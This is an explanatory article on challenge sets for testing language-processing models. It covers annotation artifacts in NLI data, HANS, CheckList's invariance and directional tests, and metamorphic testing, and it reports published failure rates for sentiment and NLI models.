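# Challenge sets as tests of robustness: invariance tests, directional tests and the choice of expected behaviour

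## What is a challenge set?

A challenge set is a collection of test inputs built to find out how a language-processing model handles a chosen phenomenon, such as negation, misspelling or people's names. Older work calls this a test suite. For most test data in the field, researchers instead collect ordinary text, ask people to label it, and hold some of it back for testing. Such data show how a model does on average. They also follow the natural frequencies of language, as Belinkov and Glass (2018) point out in *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing*, so a rare construction may hardly occur in them.

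### Five tasks

Most of the examples in this field come from a few tasks. In sentiment analysis, a model classifies texts as positive, negative or neutral. For example, "That cabin crew is extraordinary" is positive and "The company is Australian" is neutral. Both sentences come from *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020), which introduced CheckList, a method and software tool for testing language models. In duplicate-question detection, a model classifies whether two questions, typically from the website Quora, have the same meaning. "How can I become more vocal?" and "How can I become more outspoken?" are duplicates, while "Is John a teacher?" and "Is John an accredited teacher?" are not.

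Natural language inference (NLI) also works on pairs. The model has to decide whether one sentence, the hypothesis, follows from another, the premise (entailment), conflicts with it (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). For example, in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015), the premise "A soccer game with multiple males playing" entails the hypothesis "Some men are playing a sport".

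In reading comprehension, the model gets a passage and a question about it. Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) collected more than 100,000 such questions on Wikipedia articles in *SQuAD*. For example, the model must answer "What causes precipitation to fall?" by picking out "gravity" from a paragraph on meteorology. Named entity recognition means finding the names in a text and giving their type. *Introduction to the CoNLL-2003 Shared Task*, by Tjong Kim Sang and De Meulder, uses the example "U.N. official Ekeus heads for Baghdad", where the U.N. is an organisation, Ekeus a person and Baghdad a location.

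### Where the right answers come from

The gold label of a test input is the answer that counts as correct. It usually comes from people, who often disagree. For the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), the source of the soccer example, Bowman and colleagues showed crowdworkers the caption of a photo and asked for one sentence that was definitely true of the photo, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. This produced 570,000 pairs of caption and sentence. For about a tenth of them, four more people chose a label. Counting the writer's own label, each of these pairs had five judgements, and a label chosen in at least three of them became the gold label. All five agreed on 58% of these pairs. No label had a majority in 2%, and in almost 7% the gold label differed from the writer's.

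Even careful annotators can disagree about a label, because it may depend on whether two sentences describe the same event. "A boat sank in the Pacific Ocean" and "A boat sank in the Atlantic Ocean" contradict each other if they describe the same event, but the pair is neutral if they may describe different events. Neither assumption works everywhere. Bowman and colleagues observe that, on the same-event reading, a sentence about Ruth Bader Ginsburg's appointment to the US Supreme Court would contradict a sentence about somebody's sandwich. They avoided most of this difficulty in SNLI by having both sentences describe one photo. SNLI's gold labels therefore rest on a convention, and anyone who edits the sentences or moves them to another setting has to check whether it still holds.

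### Held-out accuracy and shortcuts

Researchers usually evaluate a model by splitting one dataset at random. Rajpurkar and colleagues, for example, put 80% of their articles into a training set, 10% into a development set for interim checks and 10% into a test set. The model learns from the training set, and its held-out accuracy is the share of test items on which its answer matches the gold label. This procedure exposes a model that has only memorised its training items, but not one that has learned a wrong rule that also works on the test items.

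Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, illustrate this with a small neural network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on held-out pictures that followed the same pattern, but no better than random guessing on pictures that broke it. It had learned where the object was, and nothing useful about its shape. Geirhos and colleagues call a rule a shortcut if it works on test data from the same distribution as the training data but fails on data that differ systematically. More held-out pictures with the same pattern would not have exposed the shortcut, because shape, location and even the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller) all led to the right answer. *When Benchmarks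 Mislead* (2026) describes the same problem in detectors of fake news and sarcasm, where the shortcut was the length of the text and a random 80/20 split leaves it in both the training and the test data.

In SNLI, the shortcuts came from the people who wrote the hypotheses. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple word-based classifier on the hypotheses alone. It scored 67.0%, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. One would expect a score near 34.3% without the premises, since they are needed to judge whether the hypotheses follow.

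One reason is that a worker who needs a false statement about people doing something can always write that they are sleeping. Many of the photos showed dogs, which probably made "cat" a handy contradiction. Gururangan and colleagues also suspect the instructions, which gave "There are animals outdoors" as the sample of a true sentence. "Animal" and "outdoors" turned out to be two of the strongest signs of entailment. "Sleeping", "tv" and "cat" almost never occur in entailment examples, in either the training set or the test set. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, call this a systematic gap in the data, because entailed sentences can contain these words. For example, "A tabby is dozing on the rug" entails "A cat is sleeping". A model that answered "contradiction" whenever "sleeping" appeared would get this example wrong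 but lose almost no accuracy on SNLI's own test set.

To see how much full NLI models relied on such cues, Gururangan and colleagues divided the SNLI test set into items that their premise-blind classifier got right ("Easy") and items that it got wrong ("Hard"). The best of three models scored 86.5% overall, 93.4% on the Easy items and 72.7% on the Hard ones. Some of that gap may have a cause other than the cues, because items that a simple classifier gets wrong could also be harder for a model that reads both sentences properly. The score on the Hard items is also still far above chance. The overall score therefore seems to reflect both real inference and the use of cues, in unknown proportions.

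Those models had trained on SNLI itself. Large language models mostly answer without such task-specific training, yet the weakness of the datasets has carried over. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, deleted every noun from the items of MultiNLI (MNLI), a successor to SNLI with more varied text, and measured how much of a model's performance survived:

R = 100 · (s_pert − c) / (s_clean − c)

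Here s_clean is the score on the intact items, s_pert the score after the deletion and c the score expected from chance. A model that drops from 90% to 60% on a three-label task, where chance is 33.3%, has R = 47, so it keeps a little under half of its above-chance performance. Every system that answered directly kept 36–72% on MNLI. The same systems kept 14–29% on ANLI, a dataset whose writers set out to fool strong models and so left fewer cues. The one model that reasoned before answering differed little between the two datasets (43% on MNLI and 38% on ANLI), though it was tested on only 400 items per task.

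To test whether the models' results came from having seen MNLI during training, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis made 368 new items from Wikipedia text that postdated 1 September 2026. They wrote some in MNLI's style and some to avoid its best-known cues. When they deleted the nouns, all eight language models kept more of their accuracy on the MNLI-style items (50–75%) than on the cue-free ones (37–57%). When they instead deleted the function words, including "not" and "never", the advantage reversed in all seven models they tested this way. Memorisation cannot explain this pattern, because no model had seen the items. The exact percentages are uncertain, since a single volunteer labelled most of the items and the two styles also differ in length. The models got 93–98% of the intact cue-free items right, which shows that they can draw the inference, but a high MNLI score is not good evidence that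 they did so.

### Test suites, old and new

When test data lack revealing cases, people can write their own, as language engineers were doing in the 1980s. *Framework and Resources for Natural Language Parser Evaluation* (2007) lists a 1987 Hewlett-Packard suite among the best known, along with TSNLP, a European project that ran from 1993 to 1996 and produced about 5,000 test items each in English, French and German. These suites tested parsers (programs that work out the grammatical structure of a sentence) and grammar checkers.

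In their 1996 account of the project, Lehmann, Oepen and colleagues, in *TSNLP*, set test suites against test corpora, meaning collections of naturally occurring text. The great merit of a corpus is that it is natural. The key properties of a test suite are four others:

- Systematicity. The builders classify items by phenomenon and sub-phenomenon, so that a user can see what the suite covers and how deeply.
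- Control over data. Each item isolates one phenomenon, or combines several on purpose, while everything else stays constant. TSNLP kept its vocabulary small, its sentences short and its words unambiguous wherever possible.
- Inclusion of negative data. The suite also contains inputs that a good system should reject. TSNLP's builders made them from correct sentences by replacing, adding, deleting or reordering something: "He saw the boy" became "He the boy saw". About two thirds of the English items were ungrammatical.
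- Exhaustivity. The suite aims at the whole range of relevant cases and not at a handful of interesting ones. TSNLP worked through ten core phenomena, among them agreement, negation, coordination and word order.

This makes it possible to diagnose a system's specific weaknesses. When the project tried its items on a commercial French grammar checker, the checker did well on agreement, failed on complementation (which objects and clauses a word requires) and often accepted ungrammatical items. A single accuracy figure would have hidden these differences. However, the frequencies in a test suite are artificial, so if a model fails on a third of the negation items, we can't infer how often its users will run into the failure. Lehmann and colleagues knew this, and their list of future work included tools that would relate the items to corpora to determine their frequency.

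The method then fell out of favour for what Belinkov and Glass describe as a couple of decades. In a footnote, they speculate that this was because statistical systems had arrived, and with them large-scale quantitative evaluation. Several of the challenge sets that mark the method's return date from 2017 and deal with machine translation. Sennrich's, for example, has a translation system estimate the probability of two candidate translations, one of which contains a deliberate error, such as the wrong grammatical number. It contains close to 100,000 pairs and covers five properties. Burchardt and colleagues instead covered 120 phenomena, some of them taken from TSNLP.

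The revival brought back only some of the four properties. Belinkov and Glass find that the newer sets use fewer ill-formed inputs and tend to focus on a few properties of interest, whereas the old ones aimed to be exhaustive. Most are in English, and translation and NLI are by far the most common targets. The newer sets also responded to a new problem. Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) recount in *Dynabench* that GLUE, a 2018 bundle of language tasks that its creators thought was beyond the methods of the day, was saturated within a year, while models with better-than-human benchmark scores still failed on simple challenge examples.

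### Edits and pairs

Many challenge sets consist of edited inputs. A perturbation is a controlled edit that turns an input x into a changed input x′, and the test compares the model's outputs on the two. TSNLP's boy sentences already form such a pair. The person who writes the test must also supply the expected behaviour, which is what the model should do on x′ given its output on x or a gold label. If the expectation only relates the two outputs, the test writer can say that they should be the same without knowing the right answer for x. Ribeiro and colleagues use this to test models on unlabelled tweets.

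Whether the output should stay the same depends on the task as well as the edit. In a tweet asking an airline to be the first to fly to Cuba, Ribeiro and colleagues change "Cuba" to "Canada" and expect the predicted sentiment to stay the same. This is an invariance test. In duplicate-question detection, they take two duplicate questions about the population of England and change "England" to "Turkey" in only one of them. The questions are then no longer duplicates, so a model that keeps its answer has failed. The boat example that Bowman and colleagues raised is harder. If the premise and hypothesis both read "A boat sank in the Pacific Ocean", the label is entailment. If "Pacific" becomes "Atlantic" in the hypothesis, the label should certainly change, but whether to contradiction or to neutral depends on an assumption that the sentences do not settle. So for each kind of edit and each task,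 someone has to decide whether the output should stay the same, whether it should change in a way that can be specified in advance, or whether there is no agreed answer.

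## How are challenge sets built?

A builder can write the inputs of a challenge set, find them in existing text or generate them with a program. The choice affects how large the set can be, how natural its inputs are and how much the builder can learn about the cause of a failure.

### Writing sentences by hand

Isabelle, Cherry and Foster (2017), in *A Challenge Set Approach to Evaluating Machine Translation*, wrote 108 English sentences to find where English-to-French translation systems go wrong. They wrote at least three short sentences for each type of structural difference they tested between the two languages. For example, "John misses Mary" becomes "Mary manque à John", so a translation that keeps the English order reverses who misses whom. With two exceptions, they used only words that occurred at least 100 times in their training corpus, so that a rare word would seldom explain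 a failure.

Three bilingual native speakers of French then answered one yes/no question about each translation, such as whether the verb agreed with its subject. They ignored errors elsewhere in the sentence and abstained if the system had avoided the difficulty by rephrasing. All three agreed on almost 90% of the translations.

The results differed sharply from the systems' scores on BLEU, the usual automatic metric, which measures how many short word sequences a translation shares with a human one. Two older systems were 2.3 BLEU points apart, but their success rates on the challenge set differed by only 1 point. A neural system was 0.4 BLEU points away from the better of the two, but its success rate was 21 points higher.

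A challenge set written for one translation direction is hard to reuse for the other. A system that translates "know" into French has to choose between "savoir" and "connaître", but there is no such choice in the other direction. *A Challenge Set for French --> English Machine Translation* (2018) therefore needed new sentences.

### Finding cases in a corpus

In *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies*, Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016) asked whether a neural network can learn that English verbs agree with their subjects. In "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", the verb agrees with "keys", although "cabinet" is closer. An attractor is a noun, like "cabinet", that stands between the subject and the verb and differs from the subject in number.

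Linzen and colleagues searched Wikipedia for sentences with a present-tense verb, cut each sentence off before the verb and had a network predict whether the verb would be singular or plural. The original verb gave the correct answer, so nobody had to label the sentences or identify their subjects. They obtained about 1.35 million problems this way and kept 90% for testing.

They needed so many because most natural cases are easy. A network given only the common nouns before the verb was wrong in 4.2% of cases, and the full network was wrong in 0.83%. But when the last noun before the verb was an attractor, the full network's error rate rose to 6.5% for singular subjects and 5.4% for plural ones. With four attractors, it was 17.6%. A small random sample would have contained hardly any such sentences. Natural sentences with four attractors also tend to be long and complicated, so the builder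 can't attribute all the extra errors to the attractors.

### Generating errors by rule

A program can also introduce one known error into a correct text. Sennrich (2016), in *How Grammatical is Character-level Neural Machine Translation?*, started from 22,191 English sentences with human translations into German. His program copied a translation and introduced a single error, for example by changing the singular verb "wird" to the plural "werden" or by deleting "nicht" ("not"). This produced about 97,000 contrastive pairs. A system passes a pair if it gives the human translation a higher probability than the altered copy.

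The editing rules have to be narrow, because an edit might produce another correct sentence. Sennrich changed the gender of an article only where its case and number were unambiguous. He also took 20 pairs per category that his best system had got wrong and tried to pick the correct version himself. From this he estimated that a person could get 98.5–99.9% right, depending on the category.

The pairs revealed differences between systems with similar BLEU scores. Two systems that produced German letter by letter were better at copying unfamiliar names than one that used larger pieces of words. But when more than 15 words separated subject and verb, the letter-by-letter systems got 85.2% and 82.3% of the agreement pairs right, compared with 90.7% for the other system.

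A system can fail a pair and still translate the sentence correctly. In one of Sennrich's examples, a system gave the higher probability to the ungrammatical copy of a sentence about the footballer Robert Lewandowski, but its own translation was correct. A system can also pass a pair and still make the same error in its own translation, which is one reason Isabelle and colleagues had people judge actual output. *Context in Neural Machine Translation* (2019) notes that scoring pairs also requires access to the system's probabilities, which many commercial services do not provide.

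*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Improves Context-Aware Translation with Large Language Models* (2025) still uses DiscEvalMT, a contrastive set from 2018 that covers ambiguous words and pronouns. In similar tests of grammar, a language model should give a higher probability to a grammatical sentence than to an ungrammatical version of it. *RuBLiMP* (2024) lists several ways builders have obtained such pairs, including templates, examples from linguistics publications and edited corpus text. *MultiBLiMP 1.0* (2025) draws on Universal Dependencies, a collection of 296 grammatically annotated corpora in 168 languages, and on UniMorph, a database of word forms. With these annotations, a builder can apply one procedure to many languages.

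### Filling templates

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that NLI models judge entailment by superficial matches between premise and hypothesis. They built a challenge set called HANS around three rules that such a model might follow:

- Lexical overlap. The premise entails any hypothesis made up of its words. This is wrong for "The doctor was paid by the actor" and "The doctor paid the actor".
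- Subsequence. The premise entails any unbroken stretch of its words. This is wrong for "The doctor near the actor danced" and "The actor danced".
- Constituent. The premise entails any complete grammatical unit within it. This is wrong for "If the artist slept, the actor ran" and "The artist slept".

All three rules usually give the correct label on MNLI. McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 training examples that support the overlap rule and 261 that contradict it.

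For each of three rules, HANS has five templates where the rule gives the right answer and five where it gives the wrong one. Each template has 1,000 examples, so HANS has 3 × 10 × 1,000 = 30,000 examples in total. A model that always or never answers "entailment" therefore scores 50%.

Templates also allowed McCoy and colleagues to rule out other explanations for a model's errors. They chose plausible combinations of nouns and verbs, so that a model couldn't reject a hypothesis just because it was absurd. If an example depended on a verb taking a clause, as in "The doctor believed the lawyer saw the officer", they used only verbs that occurred at least 50 times in the MNLI training set in each relevant construction. They merged contradiction and neutral into "non-entailment" because the distinction was often unclear.

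In 2019, all four models tested on HANS almost always answered correctly when the rules gave the right answer, but in most cases their accuracy fell below 10% when the rules gave the wrong one. BERT, the strongest of the four, got 0% on pairs like "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge". Crowdworkers also found HANS hard, with 76% accuracy (three linguists reached 97%), but they did about equally well on entailed and non-entailed examples, so it is unlikely that they were following the same rules as the models.

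The regularity of templates is also a weakness. When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 new examples of the same 30 kinds to the training data, most of the models did very well on HANS. Some of the improvement carried over to a separate dataset of comparisons, but when the added data included non-entailed passive sentences and no entailed ones, BERT got 0% on the entailed ones. A high score on a public template set may therefore come from training on its patterns.

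### Editing existing test items

For *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference* (2018), Naik, Ravichander and colleagues sampled items that one strong model had got wrong, sorted them by probable cause and wrote programs to produce more items of the same kind. For antonyms, the program replaced a word in a sentence from MNLI's development set with its opposite and paired the two versions, as in "I love the Cinderella story" and "I hate the Cinderella story". This gave 3,295 pairs, all labelled as contradictions. MNLI had too little material on numbers, so Naik and colleagues made 7,596 pairs from sentences in algebra problems.

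They also added distractions that should not affect the answer, such as "and true is true" at the end of every hypothesis. This clause is always true, so it does not change whether the hypothesis follows from the premise. A variant with "and false is not true" tested whether the word "not" would push models towards "contradiction". Accuracy fell by about 23 points on average, but false "contradiction" answers did not increase. The models instead gave more false "neutral" answers, probably because the extra words had the unintended effect of making the two sentences less similar.

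Automatic editing works better for some phenomena than for others. Naik and colleagues built no challenge set for real-world knowledge, which caused 12% of the errors in their analysis, because they saw no easy way to produce a large one without human input.

In *Automatic Construction of Evaluation Suites for Natural Language Generation Datasets*, Mille, Dhole and colleagues (2021) extended this approach to summarisation and other tasks with free-text output. They compared results on edited items with results on the same items before editing, because the whole test set could be easier or harder than the items they edited. They also opened their software to outside contributions and received 162 submissions from 116 people.

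More recently, builders have handed the editing to language models: in *FLUKE* (2025), GPT-4o makes the edits and people check them.

### How the routes compare

| Route | Size of the example above | Main cost | Naturalness | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing by hand | 108 sentences | Experts who write items and judge outputs | Invented but ordinary sentences | High |
| Finding cases in a corpus | About 1.35 million problems | Search, and parsing to sort the cases | Real text | Low |
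| Generating errors by rule | About 97,000 pairs | Rules specific to the language | A real translation and a spoilt copy | One known error per pair |
| Filling templates | 30,000 pairs | Design of templates and word lists | Grammatical but repetitive | High |
| Editing by rule | 3,295 antonym pairs and 7,596 number pairs | Rules and sample checks | Real text, sometimes with odd additions | Medium, because edits have side effects |
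| Editing by language model | About 100 items per test | Checking the edits | Usually fluent | Depends on the prompt and the checks |

Larger challenge sets often cover fewer kinds of phenomena. Belinkov and Glass observe that program-generated sets tend to use coarser linguistic categories, while handwritten sets cover more diverse phenomena. For example, a set of 97,000 pairs with five kinds of error gives precise figures for those five but no information about other kinds.

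### The CheckList matrix

The sets above each serve one task. Ribeiro and colleagues designed CheckList as a procedure for any task. They took the idea from software engineering, where testers often check a program's outputs without looking at its code. The user fills in a matrix whose rows are capabilities. They suggest starting with ten capabilities and adding others that matter for the task. The ten are vocabulary, taxonomy (such as synonyms and antonyms), robustness to typos and irrelevant changes, named entities, fairness, the order of events, negation, coreference (whom "he" or "she" refers to), semantic roles (who did what to whom) and logic.

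The columns are three types of test: minimum functionality tests, invariance tests and directional tests. A minimum functionality test is a set of simple labelled examples that checks one ability, like a unit test in software. One directional test adds "You are lame." to a tweet and requires that the predicted sentiment does not become more positive. A cell can hold several tests or none. Each test produces a failure rate, the share of its cases on which the model departs from the expected behaviour.

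Minimum functionality tests, unlike most challenge sets, are meant to be easy. Naik and colleagues deliberately tested models beyond normal conditions, and people can disagree about how much failures on those tests matter. A failure on a minimum functionality test, such as a sentiment model misclassifying "The food is not poor.", is harder to dismiss.

### From a template to test cases

To produce many cases for a test, the user writes a template with slots and a list of words for each slot. CheckList then forms the Cartesian product of the lists, which means every possible combination. One of Ribeiro and colleagues' templates for negation is "I {NEGATION} {POS_VERB} the {THING}." Suppose the lists are:

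- NEGATION: didn't, can't say I
- POS_VERB: love, like
- THING: food, flight, service

This gives 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 sentences, from "I didn't love the food." to "I can't say I like the service." All have the gold label "negative". With ten entries in each list, there would be 1,000 sentences.

Now suppose a model handles "didn't" correctly but not "can't say I". It fails on 6 of the 12 sentences, a failure rate of 50%. A user who had only thought of "didn't" would have measured 0%. If a user adds "don't" to the two original phrases and the model handles that correctly too, the same model fails on 6 of 18 sentences, or 33%. The rate therefore depends on the word lists, and a thousand sentences from one template are much weaker evidence than a thousand independent examples.

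CheckList helps users find words with RoBERTa, a masked language model, which is trained to fill in hidden words. The user hides a word in a sentence, as in "I really {mask} the flight.", and RoBERTa suggests "enjoyed", "liked", "loved", "regret" and so on. The user then sorts the suggestions into positive, negative and neutral lists for other tests. They still have to do some checking, since "enjoyed" fits this sentence but not after "didn't". CheckList also includes ready-made lists of names, cities, countries, nationalities and religions.

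### Negation in 2019

In November 2019, Ribeiro and colleagues tested three commercial sentiment services, along with versions of BERT and RoBERTa trained on film reviews. Google's service failed on 76.4% of the cases from the template above. The failure rates on four other minimum functionality tests for negation, in per cent, were:

| Example | Expected | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | BERT | RoBERTa |
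|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The food is not poor. | positive or neutral | 18.8 | 54.2 | 29.4 | 13.2 | 2.6 |
| This aircraft is not private. | neutral | 40.4 | 39.6 | 74.2 | 98.4 | 95.4 |
| I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't. | positive or neutral | 100.0 | 90.4 | 100.0 | 84.8 | 7.2 |
| I wouldn't say, given it's a Tuesday, that this pilot was great. | negative | 98.4 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 74.0 | 30.2 |

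The second row is not a fair test of BERT and RoBERTa, because their training data had no neutral label. In the last two rows, the commercial services failed almost every time when the negation came at the end of the sentence or far from the word it applied to. BERT also failed on most of these sentences, although it had 91.5% accuracy on the film-review sentences that contained negation. These figures describe systems from 2019 and don't show how current ones perform.

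### Does the method help people find bugs?

Ribeiro and colleagues recruited 18 people with experience in language processing and gave them two hours to test a version of BERT that detected duplicate questions. Six participants received no further help, six received descriptions of the capabilities, and six received these descriptions plus the templates and suggested words. All of them wrote only minimum functionality tests. The averages per participant were:

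| | No help | Capabilities | Capabilities and templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests written | 5.8 | 10.2 | 13.5 |
| Cases per test | 7.3 | 5.0 | 198.0 |
| Capabilities covered | 3.2 | 7.5 | 7.8 |
| Bugs worth fixing | 2.2 | 5.5 | 6.2 |

Most of the increase in bugs found came with the list of capabilities. Adding templates multiplied the number of test cases by about 40 but raised the average number of bugs found by less than one, which is within the variation between participants. With six people per group, this doesn't prove that templates are of little use, and Ribeiro and colleagues report that participants without them often missed bugs because their test cases weren't varied enough. Participants rated the severity of the bugs they found themselves, but a new rater who had written no tests gave nearly identical results overall.

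CheckList also helped a team that knew its model well. In a session of about five hours, the Microsoft team behind the sentiment service came up with roughly 30 tests and, with help from Ribeiro and colleagues, implemented about 20. The team already had its own negation benchmark, but it still found many bugs it hadn't known about. It also thought of cases that Ribeiro and colleagues had missed, such as hashtags like "#IHateYou" and implicit negation like "I wish it was good".

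### What to settle before building

The builder first chooses a phenomenon to test, and the reason for the choice affects what the results can show. Isabelle and colleagues worked from known differences between two languages, and McCoy and colleagues from a hypothesis about shortcuts. Naik and colleagues worked from the errors of a single model. Of the six models they compared, it had the highest accuracy on the ordinary MNLI data from familiar genres but the lowest on four of the six stress tests. Because the tests were aimed at that model's weaknesses, they can't rank the six fairly, though it may also have been less robust than the others.

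Existing text is a convenient source of inputs, but it may be in a large language model's training data. *RuBLiMP* removes test items that models may have been trained on. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis instead wrote new items from recent text.

A builder also has to decide whether a model may help select or write the items. If the builder keeps only items that a particular model gets wrong, the set will look harder for that model than for others. Mille and colleagues add that this kind of selection mixes up rare inputs with arbitrary or unrealistic ones, and they prefer to collect more of the rare ones. CheckList's word suggestions might introduce a milder bias, because they are words to which RoBERTa assigns high probability, and RoBERTa was also one of the models tested.

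Finally, someone has to check the gold labels, usually on a sample if the set is large. Naik and colleagues had three annotators look at 100 of their antonym pairs, and at least two annotators judged 86 of the pairs to be contradictions. Some of the others were not contradictions because swapping a word for its opposite doesn't always reverse the meaning. For example, "They can change the tone of people's voice yes" does not contradict the same sentence with "no" at the end. If the sample is representative, a model whose labels always matched the annotators' would score only about 86%.

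## When should a model's prediction stay the same?

In an invariance test, such as the one that changes "Cuba" to "Canada" in a tweet, the model's prediction should stay the same. If f(x) is the label that a model predicts for an input x, the test has five steps:

1. Choose a perturbation that is label-preserving, meaning that it leaves the gold label of the task unchanged.
2. Apply it to an input x to get x′.
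3. Run the model on both and compare f(x) with f(x′).
4. Count the case as a failure if the two outputs differ by more than a chosen tolerance.
5. Divide the number of failures by the number of cases to get the failure rate.

An invariance test assumes that the edit leaves the correct label unchanged. If the edit does change the label, the test marks a model that is right both times as having failed.

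### What the tolerance does

The strictest rule is to count every changed label as a failure. Ribeiro and colleagues are more lenient. In CheckList, a case fails only if the predicted label changes and the probability also changes by more than 0.1. They don't specify which label's probability they mean, but the natural choice is the label that the model predicted for x. If p(x) and p(x′) are the probabilities of that label before and after the edit, a case fails when

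f(x′) ≠ f(x) and |p(x′) − p(x)| > 0.1

The tolerance is useful when a prediction is near the boundary between two labels. BERT and RoBERTa had no neutral label, so Ribeiro and colleagues treated a prediction as neutral if the probability of "positive" was between 1/3 and 2/3. Suppose a new place name lowers this probability from 0.68 to 0.65. The label changes from positive to neutral, but the case still passes because the change in probability is within the tolerance.

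An invariance test that compares only predicted labels ignores large changes in probability that don't cross the decision boundary. If an edit lowers the probability of "positive" from 0.99 to 0.70, the case passes because the label is still "positive". With a threshold of 0.5, a fall from 0.51 to 0.48 would fail, although the change is only about a tenth as large.

The tolerance also helps some models more than others. With two labels and a boundary at 0.5, a changed label can only be within the tolerance if the model gave its original label a probability of 0.6 or lower. A model that is almost always at least 95% confident gets almost no benefit. Two models that change the same number of labels can therefore have different failure rates.

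### A worked example

Suppose a tester collects 500 tweets that mention a place and swaps the place name in each. The model's label changes for 60 of them, but 25 of these pass because the test tolerates changes in probability of up to 0.1. The other 35 are failures, so the failure rate is 35/500 = 7%. Without the tolerance, it would be 60/500 = 12%, so a reader needs to know the tolerance to interpret the rate. If the tweets are a random sample, 35 failures out of 500 are compatible with a true rate of roughly 5–10%.

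The failure rate also depends on which cases the tester counts. *CheckList*, the code that Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) published for their method, leaves out inputs to which an edit doesn't apply. If the 500 tweets came from a collection of 5,000 and the tester counted all 5,000, the failure rate would drop to 0.7% because most tweets would have no place name to swap.

A tester might also try ten different place names in each tweet, one at a time, and count the tweet as a failure if any of them changes the predicted label. If a model fails on 5% of single swaps and the failures are independent, it will fail on 1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40% of tweets.

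### Checking a program without knowing the answer

Invariance tests come from software engineering. A test oracle is a procedure for distinguishing correct from incorrect behaviour. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, describes the lack of automatic oracles as a bottleneck, because programs can generate many test inputs but a person often still has to judge the outputs. In language processing, the oracle is usually a set of gold labels, which people have to supply.

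In *Metamorphic Testing*, Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998) proposed a way to test programs whose outputs are hard to verify. The tester derives new inputs from old ones and checks a relation that must hold between the outputs. One of their examples is a program that finds the shortest route between two points in a network. In a large network, it is hard to verify that no shorter route exists. But if every link has the same length in both directions, the shortest distance from A to B must equal the shortest distance from B to A. The tester can run the program both ways, and if the distances differ, at least one of them is wrong.

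Chen and colleagues illustrate this with a faulty program. As it explores the network, it should keep the shorter of the old and new distances to each point, but it always keeps the new one. For one pair of points it returns a distance of 34, which looks plausible. The tester finds the error by also running the program on the reverse route and on the two halves of the route.

The example also shows two limits of the method. The tester has to decide which part of the output to compare, because there may be two equally short routes and only the distances have to match. The relation also fails if some links are one-way, and a tester who overlooked this would report errors in a correct program.

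Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, found 44 papers that apply metamorphic testing to language, none from before 2018. These papers contained 191 distinct relations, and the most common expectation was that the outputs should be equivalent. Ribeiro and colleagues name metamorphic tests as the inspiration for their invariance and directional tests.

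### Passing while wrong

An invariance test checks only whether a model's prediction stays the same after an edit, so the tester can use any text that the edit applies to, labelled or not. But a model can pass while being wrong about both the original and the edited text. For example, a model that predicts "neutral" for every tweet has a failure rate of 0%.

Barr and colleagues call an oracle complete if it accepts all correct behaviour, and sound if everything it accepts is correct. An invariance test is complete if the edit preserves the label, because two correct predictions will then be the same. It is not sound, because two identical predictions can both be wrong.

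Cho and colleagues measured how often errors go undetected in this way. They tested GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B and Hermes 2, a fine-tuned open model, with 36 relations on datasets that had gold labels. In natural language inference, the models got the original item wrong in about 29% of cases. The relation still held in roughly four fifths of these, so the metamorphic test missed most of the errors on the original items. In about 13% of cases, the model was right on the original item but the relation failed, a problem that the labels alone would not have revealed. Many of these failures are probably errors on the edited item, although some may be due to bad edits. A few of the relations required the output to change, so the figures don't measure invariance alone.

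In one example, GPT-4 had to decide whether a man who was playing an instrument was performing. It answered "neutral", which was correct, since he might have been playing at home. After a paraphrase, it changed its answer to "entailment". The mismatch was enough to flag the pair without a gold label, but a person still had to work out which answer was wrong.

### Sentiment models in 2019 and 2020

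Ribeiro and colleagues ran five invariance tests on sentiment models, using unlabelled tweets about airlines. They queried the commercial services in November 2019 and got similar results in April 2020. The failure rates, in per cent and with the tolerance of 0.1, were:

| Edit | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swap two neighbouring letters | 5.6 | 10.2 | 10.4 | 5.2 | 3.8 |
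| Add a random link or Twitter handle | 9.6 | 13.4 | 24.8 | 11.4 | 7.4 |
| Change a place name | 7.0 | 20.8 | 14.8 | 7.6 | 6.4 |
| Change a person's name | 2.4 | 15.1 | 9.1 | 6.6 | 2.4 |
| Replace a neutral word with another | 9.4 | 16.2 | 12.4 | 10.2 | 10.2 |

Every system failed on every kind of edit, even though nobody had selected the edits to cause errors. The links and handles, for example, were random strings. Adding them changed the Amazon service's prediction for about a quarter of the tweets, although Amazon listed social media as a use for the service. Google's service was most sensitive to changes in place names.

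A single robustness score would have hidden these differences. A company analysing tweets full of links would have had reason to avoid Amazon's service, but on misspelt text that service was about as good as Google's.

RoBERTa's predictions were fairly stable, with the lowest or joint-lowest failure rate in four of the five rows, but it was a poor choice for texts that might be neutral. It mislabelled 81.8% of simple neutral sentences such as "The company is Australian". BERT mislabelled 94.6% of them, and the commercial services 0–7.6%.

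The same kind of test revealed problems in other tasks. In duplicate-question detection, swapping two neighbouring letters changed BERT's prediction in 18.2% of cases and RoBERTa's in 12.0%. In reading comprehension, a version of BERT failed on 11.6% of questions with such a typo. In a question about the ideal "duty" of a Newcomen engine, an early steam engine, changing "duty" to "udty" changed the model's answer from 7 million to 5 million.

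### Newer models and in-context learning

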